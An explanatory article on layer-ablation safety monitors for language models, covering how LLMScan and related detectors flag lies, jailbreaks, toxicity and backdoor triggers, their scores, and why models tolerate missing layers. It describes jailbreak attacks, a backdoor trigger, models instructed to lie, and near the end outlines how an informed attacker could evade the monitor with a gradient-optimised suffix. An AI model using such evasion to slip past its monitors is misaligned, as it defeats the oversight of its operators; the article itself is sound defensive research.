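# How self-repair and layer redundancy affect layer-ablation signals for safety monitoring

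## What is layer ablation, and why might it reveal unsafe behaviour?

Layer ablation is a method for studying a neural network in which a researcher disables one layer while the network is running and measures how much the output changes. It resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. In work on large language models, layer ablation is used both to explain what a layer contributes and to detect unsafe behaviour. Some safety monitors disable each layer in turn for every incoming prompt and pass the resulting measurements to a classifier, which predicts whether the model is about to produce something harmful. Such a classifier can work if the measurements differ between dangerous and ordinary prompts, even if no one can explain why.

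### How a language model turns text into scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the tokens that follow one at a time. It first turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many safety studies, has 32 layers, according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025). Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, a small network of artificial neurons, transforms each token's vector separately.

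Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two steps:

x̃ = x + Attention(x)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the vector for one token as it enters the layer. (The attention step also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and the formulas leave out some small normalising steps.)

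The residual stream is the running total of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Ablating a layer is easy because the rest of the model can still run when that layer's output is removed from the sum.

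The model normalises the vector after the last layer. In a common version, RMSNorm, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, σ, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. An unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If σ is held fixed, each token's logit is a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum to credit individual layers with shares of a logit. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one layer rescales all the remaining terms.

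Some recent models no longer use a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with several parallel streams, which are mixed at every layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) write the update for this design as a mixture of the old streams plus the layer's output. Setting the output to zero leaves the mixing in place, so "skipping the layer" could mean removing only the output or removing the mixing as well. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design, in which later layers draw on a learned weighting of earlier outputs. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Much of the safety research relies on models that have one, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

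### What goes in place of the missing output

The layers after an ablated one still need an input, so ablation has to replace the missing output with something, most simply a vector of zeros. Zeroing a whole layer's output is the same as skipping the layer, since the layer then adds nothing to its input (x + 0 = x). *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025) describes this as turning the layer into an identity function. Skipping needs no second prompt or stored data, which suits a monitor that has to handle whatever a user types. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value. A network trained with every layer present may never have processed a stream missing one layer's contribution, so some of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the layer's information.

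Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method deletes information that varies across the reference set and preserves what is constant. This can be a problem for safety work if the reference set consists entirely of harmful requests, because the average could still carry whatever marks a request as harmful, and the ablation would leave it in place.

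Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly drawn prompt. Each replacement is therefore a vector that the model actually produces, and McGrath and colleagues think this is probably the most principled option. It is also noisy, and the effect varied substantially across the 15 replacement prompts they used. Averaging the effects of many replacements differs from inserting the average replacement once, because later layers do not respond linearly.

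Patching from a paired prompt replaces a layer's output with its output on a second, deliberately chosen prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying a layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. If the model then shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer was carrying information about the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation instead tests which layers carry information about the language. Terminology varies between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda count one direction of paired patching as resample ablation, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes independently drawn replacements from counterfactual ones. Paired patching can isolate specific information,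 but a monitor would need a harmless counterpart for every suspicious prompt, and none is available at run time.

### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to count what a layer did for the logit of a chosen token. The total effect compares the intact model with one in which the layer is missing and everything after it recomputes:

total effect = logit (intact) − logit (layer ablated, later layers free to react)

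The direct effect makes the same comparison but keeps every other component's output, and σ, at its value from the intact run:

direct effect = logit (intact) − logit (layer ablated, everything else frozen)

The direct effect of skipping a layer is that layer's own term in the sum. We subtract the ablated logit from the intact one, so a layer that helped gets a positive number. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the signs.

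An imaginary three-layer model shows how much the two can differ. If we ignore the embedding and hold σ at 1, its layers add 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5 to the logit of "Rome".

| Run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Layer 2 skipped, the others frozen | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Layer 2 skipped, layer 3 free to react | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

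The direct effect of layer 2 is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. Layer 1 comes earlier, so its output doesn't change. Layer 3 now takes its input from a stream without layer 2's output, and in this example it adds 1.7 instead of 0.5. The total effect is therefore only 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, less than half the direct effect.

The total effect can also exceed the direct effect. If layer 3 had depended on layer 2's output, and its contribution had dropped to 0 without it, the total effect would have been 2.5. The divisor also changes the total effect. If σ shrank from 1 to 0.9 in the last row of the table, the logit would be 2.7 / 0.9 = 3.0 and the total effect would be 0.5. In a real 32-layer model, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Presumably those layers affect the output mostly through later ones.

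### A profile of 32 numbers

A layer-importance profile records how the output for a single prompt changes when each layer is skipped in turn. A 32-layer model needs 33 runs, one normal and one for each skipped layer. If the measure is a logit, the profile is a list of 32 total effects. *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024), a monitor of this type, uses the logit of the answer's first token. Zhao and colleagues use a coarser measure, which is whether a separate judge's verdict on the whole answer changes.

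The monitors assume that harmful and normal processing depend on different layers and therefore produce profiles of different shapes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a few layers dominated the profile when Llama-2-7B truthfully named Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic. When the model was instructed to lie, it answered "Paris", and the high values spread over many more layers. One question cannot establish a pattern, but it shows the kind of difference a classifier would detect.

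There is some causal evidence that particular layers matter for how models handle harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues removed runs of adjacent layers from three open models and found that, for more than 90% of harmful requests, removing at least one such run turned a refusal into compliance. This count is generous because a request qualified if removing any run of layers had that effect. In Llama-2-7B, the layers responsible were mostly in the early-to-middle part of the model.

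Other papers find the difference between harmful and benign prompts at other depths. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) finds that the lower layers process malicious and normal queries identically, and that the two diverge only in higher layers. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), by contrast, reports that simple classifiers told the two apart from the model's intermediate vectors with more than 95% accuracy, and could do so in the early layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) finds a harm signal that rises steadily with depth on harmful prompts but stays flat or oscillates on benign ones. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) perturbs layers to measure their sensitivity and finds that the second- and third-ranked layers are often close to the first.

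A monitor does not need a single "safety layer", because a classifier can use all 32 numbers at once. The more serious gap is that most studies in this second group examine the stream without ablating anything. If a classifier can tell harmful from harmless prompts using the vector at layer 10, the information is present there, but that does not show that layer 10 produces it, or that skipping the layer would change the output by different amounts for the two kinds of prompt.

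### Refusal, kinds of prompt, and AUC

Developers train chat models to answer acceptable requests and refuse dangerous ones. A refusal usually shows in the opening words, such as "I'm sorry". Models do not always refuse harmful requests or answer benign ones, so *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases into four pools, by whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. Models also refuse harmless requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities.

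Studies of monitors mainly use three kinds of prompt. A benign prompt is an acceptable request, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. A plainly harmful prompt is an open request for something the model normally refuses. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded to get the model to comply, for example one wrapped in a story. Jailbreaks are the main reason to want a monitor, since the model already refuses most plainly harmful prompts.

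A layer-ablation profile built on the first token could mislead, because it might separate harmful prompts from benign ones only by detecting refusal. The reply to a plainly harmful prompt tends to begin with an apology, and the reply to a benign one with an answer. A successful jailbreak removes the refusal, so the monitor then needs some trace of the harm itself. There are signs that such a trace exists. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that the harmfulness signal can survive jailbreaks that suppress refusal. *HARC* (2026) finds the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These findings leave open whether skipping layers would expose the harmfulness signal.

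Detectors are usually judged by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–benign pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so the operator still has to choose a threshold for the alarm. If harmful prompts are rare, even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms.

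### The damaged model

A profile is built from runs in which a layer has been ablated, and later layers may compensate for the missing one. In the three-layer sum, layer 3 made up for 1.2 of the 2.0 that layer 2 had supplied. Real models show the same effect, known as self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter model, changes in later components restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. A low number in a profile can therefore mean that the layer did little, or that it did a lot and later layers compensated. Someone trying to explain the layer would be wrong to read the second case as the first, but compensation may not make a detector less accurate. If it shrank every number by the same factor, a classifier could still tell the profiles apart, but if it shrank them by different amounts on harmful and benign prompts, it might hide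 the difference that the monitor depends on, or even increase it.

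## How do monitors built on layer ablation work, and what have they achieved?

LLMScan, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is the main example of a monitor built on layer ablation. It skips each layer in turn, records the raw changes without correcting for compensation, and uses a small classifier to find patterns that separate normal behaviour from misbehaviour.

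### From a prompt to a verdict

LLMScan first runs the model normally and stores the logit of the answer's first token and some of the attention scores, which are the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It then skips the layers one at a time and subtracts each new first-token logit from the normal one to get the layer's total effect. Zhang and colleagues' formula for this effect is ambiguous when skipping a layer changes which token ranks first, because the second logit could belong to either the original token or the new top token. Suppose "Rome" scores 20 in the normal run, and skipping a layer lowers it to 12 while "The" leads with 18. The effect is 8 if the second logit is the one for "Rome" and 2 if it is the one for "The".

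LLMScan also measures the influence of each token in the prompt. It replaces each token in turn with a hyphen and calculates the Euclidean distance between the original and new attention scores. To save time, it uses only nine attention heads (the first, middle and last head in each of the first, middle and last layers). Zhang and colleagues chose attention scores for this step because they respond more strongly than logits. Replacing a token typically moved the attention scores by a distance of 2 to 3, but changed the logits by less than 0.2.

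Prompts vary in length, so LLMScan reduces the token effects to five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). It uses the layer effects directly, since the number of layers is fixed. A 32-layer model gives 37 numbers per prompt, and a 30-token prompt takes 63 runs: one normal, 32 with a layer skipped and 30 with a token replaced. This takes a few seconds but can finish before the user sees any of the answer.

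The numbers go to a multilayer perceptron trained on labelled examples. The paper's main text describes one network that receives all 37 numbers, but its appendix describes two, one for the layer effects and one for the token statistics. In the appendix version, LLMScan averages the logarithms of the two networks' probabilities and raises an alarm if the result corresponds to a probability above 0.5. For example, if the token network gives 0.9 and the layer network 0.4, the combined value is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, which raises an alarm even though the layer network's value is below 0.5. A good score for the whole system therefore does not by itself show that the layer profile works.

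### Scores on held-out prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 14 datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, they trained a detector on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, using one fixed random seed. Five datasets cover lying, three cover jailbreaks, one covers toxic language and five cover backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic".

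The three jailbreak datasets use different attacks. GCG searches for a near-gibberish string to append to a harmful request. AutoDAN produces more readable text by repeated rewriting, and PAP adds persuasion to the request, such as a claim of academic interest.

The average AUC was above 0.98, and half of the 20 lie detectors scored 1.00. The table gives ranges across models and datasets for three of the tasks. Its last row comes from an earlier version of the paper, which tested social bias instead of backdoors.

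| Task | Whole detector, AUC | Whole detector, accuracy | Layer effects only, accuracy | Token effects only, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.92–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.80–0.99 | 0.71–0.98 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Bias | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.59–0.78 |

The layer profile does well on its own. For toxicity, it is as accurate as the whole detector, so the token statistics add almost nothing. For jailbreaks, it averages 0.96, against about 0.98 for the whole detector. In one case, lies about maths problems in Llama-3.1, it does much better than the whole detector, scoring 0.99 against 0.88.

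In the version of the paper that tested bias, Zhang and colleagues write that layer effects beat token effects in 35 of 52 comparisons, but the scores in their table give 34 wins, 11 losses and 7 ties. The advantage disappeared for jailbreaks, where layer effects won five comparisons, lost six and tied one. Token effects were better on all four models for GCG, perhaps because its gibberish strings disturb the attention scores directly. Layer effects were better on three of the four models for PAP, which uses prompts in fluent English.

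Representation engineering (RepE), which does not use ablation, was also competitive on jailbreaks. It learns how a concept such as harmlessness appears in a model's internal vectors, then checks for it during a single normal run. RepE was more accurate than LLMScan in seven of the 12 jailbreak tests and less accurate in four. But its accuracy fell to 0.70 for AutoDAN on Llama-3.1, while LLMScan's never went below 0.95.

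### What counts as normal

A detector learns a contrast between two classes, so its score depends on what the "normal" class contains. In LLMScan's jailbreak task, the normal examples are plainly harmful prompts with no attack added, including requests for a blog post promoting the benefits of drinking bleach, instructions for making a gun fully automatic, and a tutorial on counterfeit goods. Zhang and colleagues describe the contrast as refusals versus jailbreak responses. An AUC of 0.99 here means that a jailbreak prompt almost always scores higher than a harmful prompt with no attack.

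The jailbreak tests contain no benign prompts, which matter most in deployment because nearly all prompts there are benign. The model answers both yoga questions and jailbreaks, so if the detector has learned to recognise compliance, it could raise an alarm on a yoga question. The tests give no estimate of how often that would happen.

The backdoor task has the same limitation. Its normal examples are harmful instructions, such as a request to create a fake news account that spreads misinformation, and its abnormal examples are the same instructions with the trigger inserted.

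In the lie task, the normal class consists of ordinary questions and the other class of similar questions preceded by an instruction to lie. Zhang and colleagues drew each instruction at random from a list of 16, and 13 of those contain the word "lie". A simple text search would catch most of them without running the model at all. The layer detector does not receive the text, but the instruction changes the input to every layer, so the profile may reflect the instruction rather than anything specific to lying. The published toxicity example has a similar problem. It compares a prompt to say one sentence when someone beats you with the same prompt containing the word "toxic". (An automatic scorer, Perspective API, decides whether a response counts as toxic.)

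The bias task did not have this shortcut, because every prompt was a multiple-choice question in the same format and the biased and fair classes differed in the answer the model gave. The AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.78. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn biased and fair answers from training data in the same way, so the two leave similar traces. Alternatively, the other tasks may have been easier because the wording of the prompts revealed the class. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. A useful test would be to put jailbreak-style wording around harmless requests and check whether the detector still flagged them.

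### The shapes of the profiles

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the distribution of layer effects in each class. The effects were widely spread for true answers to general-knowledge questions, with very high values in a few layers, and more even for lies. The Rome and Paris example therefore reflects a broader pattern, though Llama-3.1 was a partial exception because its lies also produced sharp peaks.

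Jailbreak responses, by contrast, had more widely spread effects than refusals in all four models on the GCG dataset, with a larger interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values). The interquartile range was also larger for toxic responses than for non-toxic ones. The effects were more spread out for biased responses than for fair ones in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, but the two classes looked similar in the Llama-2 models.

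A wide spread of layer effects therefore indicates normal behaviour when the task is to detect lies, but misbehaviour when the task is to detect jailbreaks. A rule that flagged every widely spread profile would catch jailbreaks but also flag true answers. This may be one reason why LLMScan needs a separately trained detector for each kind of misbehaviour, although a classifier with access to all the layer effects can use more than their spread.

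The proposed explanations are less certain than the patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge sits in a few layers, so skipping one of them badly disrupts a true answer, whereas lying doesn't draw on that knowledge. For jailbreaks, they suggest that the layers are "more active" than during a refusal. But the total effect of skipping a layer doesn't measure how active it is, because later layers can compensate. The wider spread for jailbreaks could mean that the layers contribute more, that the rest of the model compensates less, or both.

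The choice of token could also affect the shape of the profiles. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, while compliant answers can begin in many ways. If several layers independently push the model towards "I'm sorry", skipping any one of them may barely change the first token's logit. The narrow refusal profiles would then reflect how robust that opening is to skipping a layer, and would reveal little about how the model processes harm.

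LLMScan's experiments do not show which of these readings is correct, because they measure only whether a classifier can separate the profiles. They do not compare total effects with direct effects or estimate how much later layers compensate. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025), which detects misbehaviour by perturbing the model's encoding of token positions, raises a related concern that LLMScan's many perturbations "may compromise fidelity and interpretability". This problem would weaken LLMScan's explanations more than its detection scores.

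### Jailbreaks against benign prompts

A 2023 study skipped layers on harmful prompts to find out how models refuse them. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 systematisation turns similar interventions into detectors and adds a comparison with benign prompts. It tests the detectors on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the benign examples. The jailbreak prompts are ones that succeeded, so the model answers both classes and the detector cannot rely on refusal to tell them apart.

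The layer detector removes each layer and each run of three adjacent layers in turn, and records the size of the change in the first-token logits. If it reduces each change to one number, a 32-layer model gives 32 + 30 = 62 numbers, which go to a multilayer perceptron. Unlike LLMScan, it takes absolute values, so it cannot distinguish layers that raise a logit from layers that lower it. Removing three layers at once might expose functions that neighbouring layers share, but Zhao and colleagues do not report separate scores for single-layer and three-layer removal.

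They built three other main detectors. The token detector replaces tokens in the prompt and summarises the resulting logit changes. The "neuron" detector fits a simple classifier to the internal vector at each layer and combines the classifiers' probabilities. The representation detector measures how close those vectors are to the average vectors for benign and harmful examples. The last two detectors use vectors from a normal run, without ablating anything.

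| Detector | Intervenes on the model or prompt? | Jailbreak F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught | Backdoor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Yes | 0.712–0.923 | 69–96% | 0.646–0.979 |
| Token | Yes | 0.430–0.881 | 47–92% | 0.556–0.909 |
| Neuron | No | 0.977–0.997 | 100% | 0.939–0.980 |
| Representation | No | 0.946–0.992 | 91–100% | 0.923–0.992 |

F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of adversarial prompts caught). Zhao and colleagues call recall the "detection success rate". In their abstract, they report over 95% "detection accuracy" for the causal features, but in the introduction they call the same result a detection success rate. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%.

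Removing layers contributes very little to that headline result. The layer detector caught more than 95% of adversarial prompts in only two of its 36 tests, while the neuron detector did so in 33. Neither reached 95% on hallucination, which Zhao and colleagues tested with questions that tend to draw false answers. Only a detector that combined all four kinds of feature exceeded 95% on hallucination for all three models.

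It is possible to work out the false-alarm rate from the published scores, because the test sets contain equal numbers of benign and adversarial prompts. If r is recall and f is the share of benign prompts flagged, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), so f = 2r / F1 − 1 − r

The layer detector caught 94.4% of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B. Its F1 score of 0.873 at that recall implies that it also flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts. Across the jailbreak tests, its implied false-alarm rate is 12–22% for Llama-2-7B, 25–26% for Qwen and 8–12% for Llama-3.1, compared with 0.6–5% for the neuron detector. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were a jailbreak, a monitor that caught 94% of jailbreaks and flagged 22% of benign prompts would correctly flag 94 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag almost 22,000.

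The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with LLMScan on the two models and two attacks that both papers used. On GCG and AutoDAN, the layer detector of Zhao and colleagues has an implied accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, while LLMScan's layer effects alone scored 0.95 to 0.99. LLMScan would be expected to score higher if it gained from the contrast between refusal and compliance, but the gap doesn't prove this because the two detectors also differ in their features, training data and prompts.

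Still, the layer detector performs well above chance when the model complies with both classes, so layer-removal profiles must contain information about something besides refusal. It is less clear whether that information is about harm. Alpaca instructions are ordinary requests, while the attacks use gibberish suffixes or elaborate rewriting, so the profiles may reflect the unusual wording.

### Unseen attacks and informed attackers

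LLMScan's published tests never train on one dataset and test on another, so a detector trained on GCG examples is tested only on other GCG examples. The paper also tests the detection of lying in longer dialogues, where AUCs ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, but the models were still instructed to lie. An outside comparison, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), also trained a separate LLMScan classifier for each pair of model and attack, with the same 70/30 split. High scores in this setup show that the profiles of known attacks are separable, but an operator would also need to know how the detector performs on an attack that appears after training.

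Zhao and colleagues trained their jailbreak detectors on GCG and AutoDAN, then tested them on those two attacks and on two unseen ones, AmpleGCG and PAIR. The layer detector's average F1 barely changed, from 0.845 on the familiar attacks to 0.837 on the unseen ones. But there was one large drop on Llama-3.1, where the detector caught 96% of GCG prompts and only 73% of AmpleGCG prompts.

The unseen attacks also closely resemble the familiar ones. AmpleGCG is a model trained to generate suffixes like those GCG finds, and PAIR, like AutoDAN, rewrites a request in readable language. All four sets start from the same collection of harmful requests, AdvBench. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which covers a wider range of attacks, warns that detectors fitted to narrow threats lose much of their performance on unfamiliar ones. This warning is about detectors with access to a model's internals in general and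 includes no figure for layer ablation.

An attacker might also know about the monitor and design prompts to evade it. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan only against attackers who were unaware of it. They argue that even an attacker with full access to the model would find evasion difficult, because each layer effect comes from a separate intervention and so is unsuited to gradient-based optimisation, which GCG uses to find its suffixes.

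This argument is weak for the layer profile. Skipping a layer leaves an ordinary neural network with one layer fewer, and an attacker can calculate gradients through that network just as through the intact one. The attacker could then search for a suffix that makes the model comply and also keeps the 32 layer effects close to those of a normal prompt. This attack would be possible, though each step would need about 33 times as much computation as an attack on the model alone.

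## Why can a model lose a whole layer and barely change its answer?

A layer-ablation monitor depends on the output changing measurably when each layer is removed, but the change is small for most layers of most language models. Self-repair is one reason, but a model can also tolerate the loss passively, with every later layer producing much the same output as before. This is possible because the other layers' contributions remain in the residual stream, and some may nearly duplicate the missing one.

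### Many paths, most of the work on short ones

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do. A three-block network computes

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

At each block, the signal can go through f or around it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block closes half of them. An ordinary network without the additions has a single path, and deleting any layer breaks it. (The path count is a simplification. The contribution of f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) splits cleanly into two paths only if f₂ is linear, which it isn't.)

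Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained networks without retraining. A conventional 15-layer network fell to chance accuracy whichever layer they removed. In a residual network with 54 blocks, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. The error rate was only about 20% after 10 deletions, but performance dropped severely after 20 deletions.

The lengths of the paths help to explain this. More than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the training signal came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. Short paths are more likely to avoid a deleted block. If d of n blocks are missing, the share of paths of length x that survive is

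C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With one block missing, 81% of 10-block paths survive, compared with 50% of 27-block paths. With ten missing, 34% of 5-block paths survive but only about 1 in 2,800 of the 27-block ones. A network that relies on its short paths therefore loses much less than the total path count suggests.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

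### Small and similar updates

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) argues more directly that a layer should be removable with little effect if it changes the residual stream only slightly. Deleting a layer removes only one of many terms from the stream, but the terms aren't independent, because the deletion also changes the input to every later layer. If the deleted layer made only a slight change, the next layer's input is almost the same as before. The same reasoning applies to a block of layers whose output resembles its input. It also implies that late layers should be easier to remove than early ones, since fewer later layers are affected.

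However, a small change to the stream could still matter if the output is very sensitive to changes in that direction. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process images and text, distinguishes geometric redundancy, where a layer barely changes the vector, from functional redundancy, where it barely changes performance on a task. The paper proves that geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy, provided that the expected answer varies smoothly with the vector.

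Neighbouring layers may also duplicate each other's work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a language model's loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to its depth. It attributes this to ensemble averaging, in which many similar layers make similar, imperfect corrections whose errors partly cancel. Removing one such layer would change the output only slightly. The paper infers the averaging from the scaling pattern, so this is weaker evidence than a deletion experiment. It also finds two groups of layers that play different roles in recalling facts, and suggests that averaging happens within each group. A layer could then be replaceable by its neighbours but not by layers elsewhere in the model.

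### The deletion experiments of 2024

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that their order is partly flexible. The first layer was again the exception. Without it, the models spread probability thinly over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the embedding. GPT-2 tolerated deletions better than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

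Other researchers removed many layers at once to make models cheaper to run. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, then removed the layers that changed the vector's direction least. Llama-2-13B kept 91.6% of its average benchmark score after losing 10 of its 40 layers. This figure somewhat overstates how much ability the model kept, because the intact model scored about as well as guessing on at least two of the 13 benchmarks.

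Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of adjacent layers and then briefly retrained the models. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Retraining changed these scores only modestly, but it made the models much better at predicting ordinary text.

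### How models use their depth

The late layers of a model seem to work side by side, each adjusting the current prediction without depending much on the others. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped each layer of Llama-3.1-70B in turn on ten school maths problems and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Those outputs changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half still had just as important an effect on the predicted token.

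If later layers' outputs barely change when a layer is skipped, the total effect of skipping it should be close to its direct effect, and a profile would be easier to interpret at those depths. But a change that is small relative to the whole output vector can still have a large effect on one logit, so this finding doesn't rule out self-repair.

In a second test, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping most layers in the second half of the model then had almost no effect. This matters for monitors that read the first token of the answer, as LLMScan does. Skipping a late layer may change that token's logit but barely affect the information that the rest of the answer draws from the prompt.

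*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar division in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The transition from building new features to refining existing ones came at a fairly stable fraction of the depth, regardless of model size, and training for long chains of reasoning did not move it deeper. The paper acknowledges that its measures of depth are somewhat unstable.

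### Tolerance varies with depth, task and input

Removing the first layers usually does the most damage, but the effect depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on looking up a value stored under a given key. Removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing a later one had almost no effect. Men and colleagues removed layers containing about 27% of Llama-2-7B's parameters, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. Its score on XSum, a news summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Testing only on exam questions would have suggested that the missing layers were dispensable.

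Gromov and colleagues likewise found that any pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. They suggested that the deeper layers are needed for reasoning. However, part of the damage came from how they chose layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) ranked layers by how much removing them reduced accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, and could remove 22% of the layers while keeping accuracy above 75%.

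Which layers look redundant can depend on how their importance is measured. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used single-layer ablation to pick the seven least important layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then removed them. When they judged importance by perplexity on web text, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 6.2 to 14.7. When they judged it by performance on common-sense questions, perplexity on the same articles rose to 110. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 17.5 and 8,624. They conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a model but depends on the data and the objective. A layer that looks redundant on benign prompts may therefore not be redundant on harmful ones.

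Models also differ in how well they tolerate skipped layers. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in a whole sequence over several rounds. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its original accuracy on GSM8K and Qwen kept 6%. Averaged over four maths and coding tasks, Qwen kept 85% of its accuracy with two layers skipped and 43% with four.

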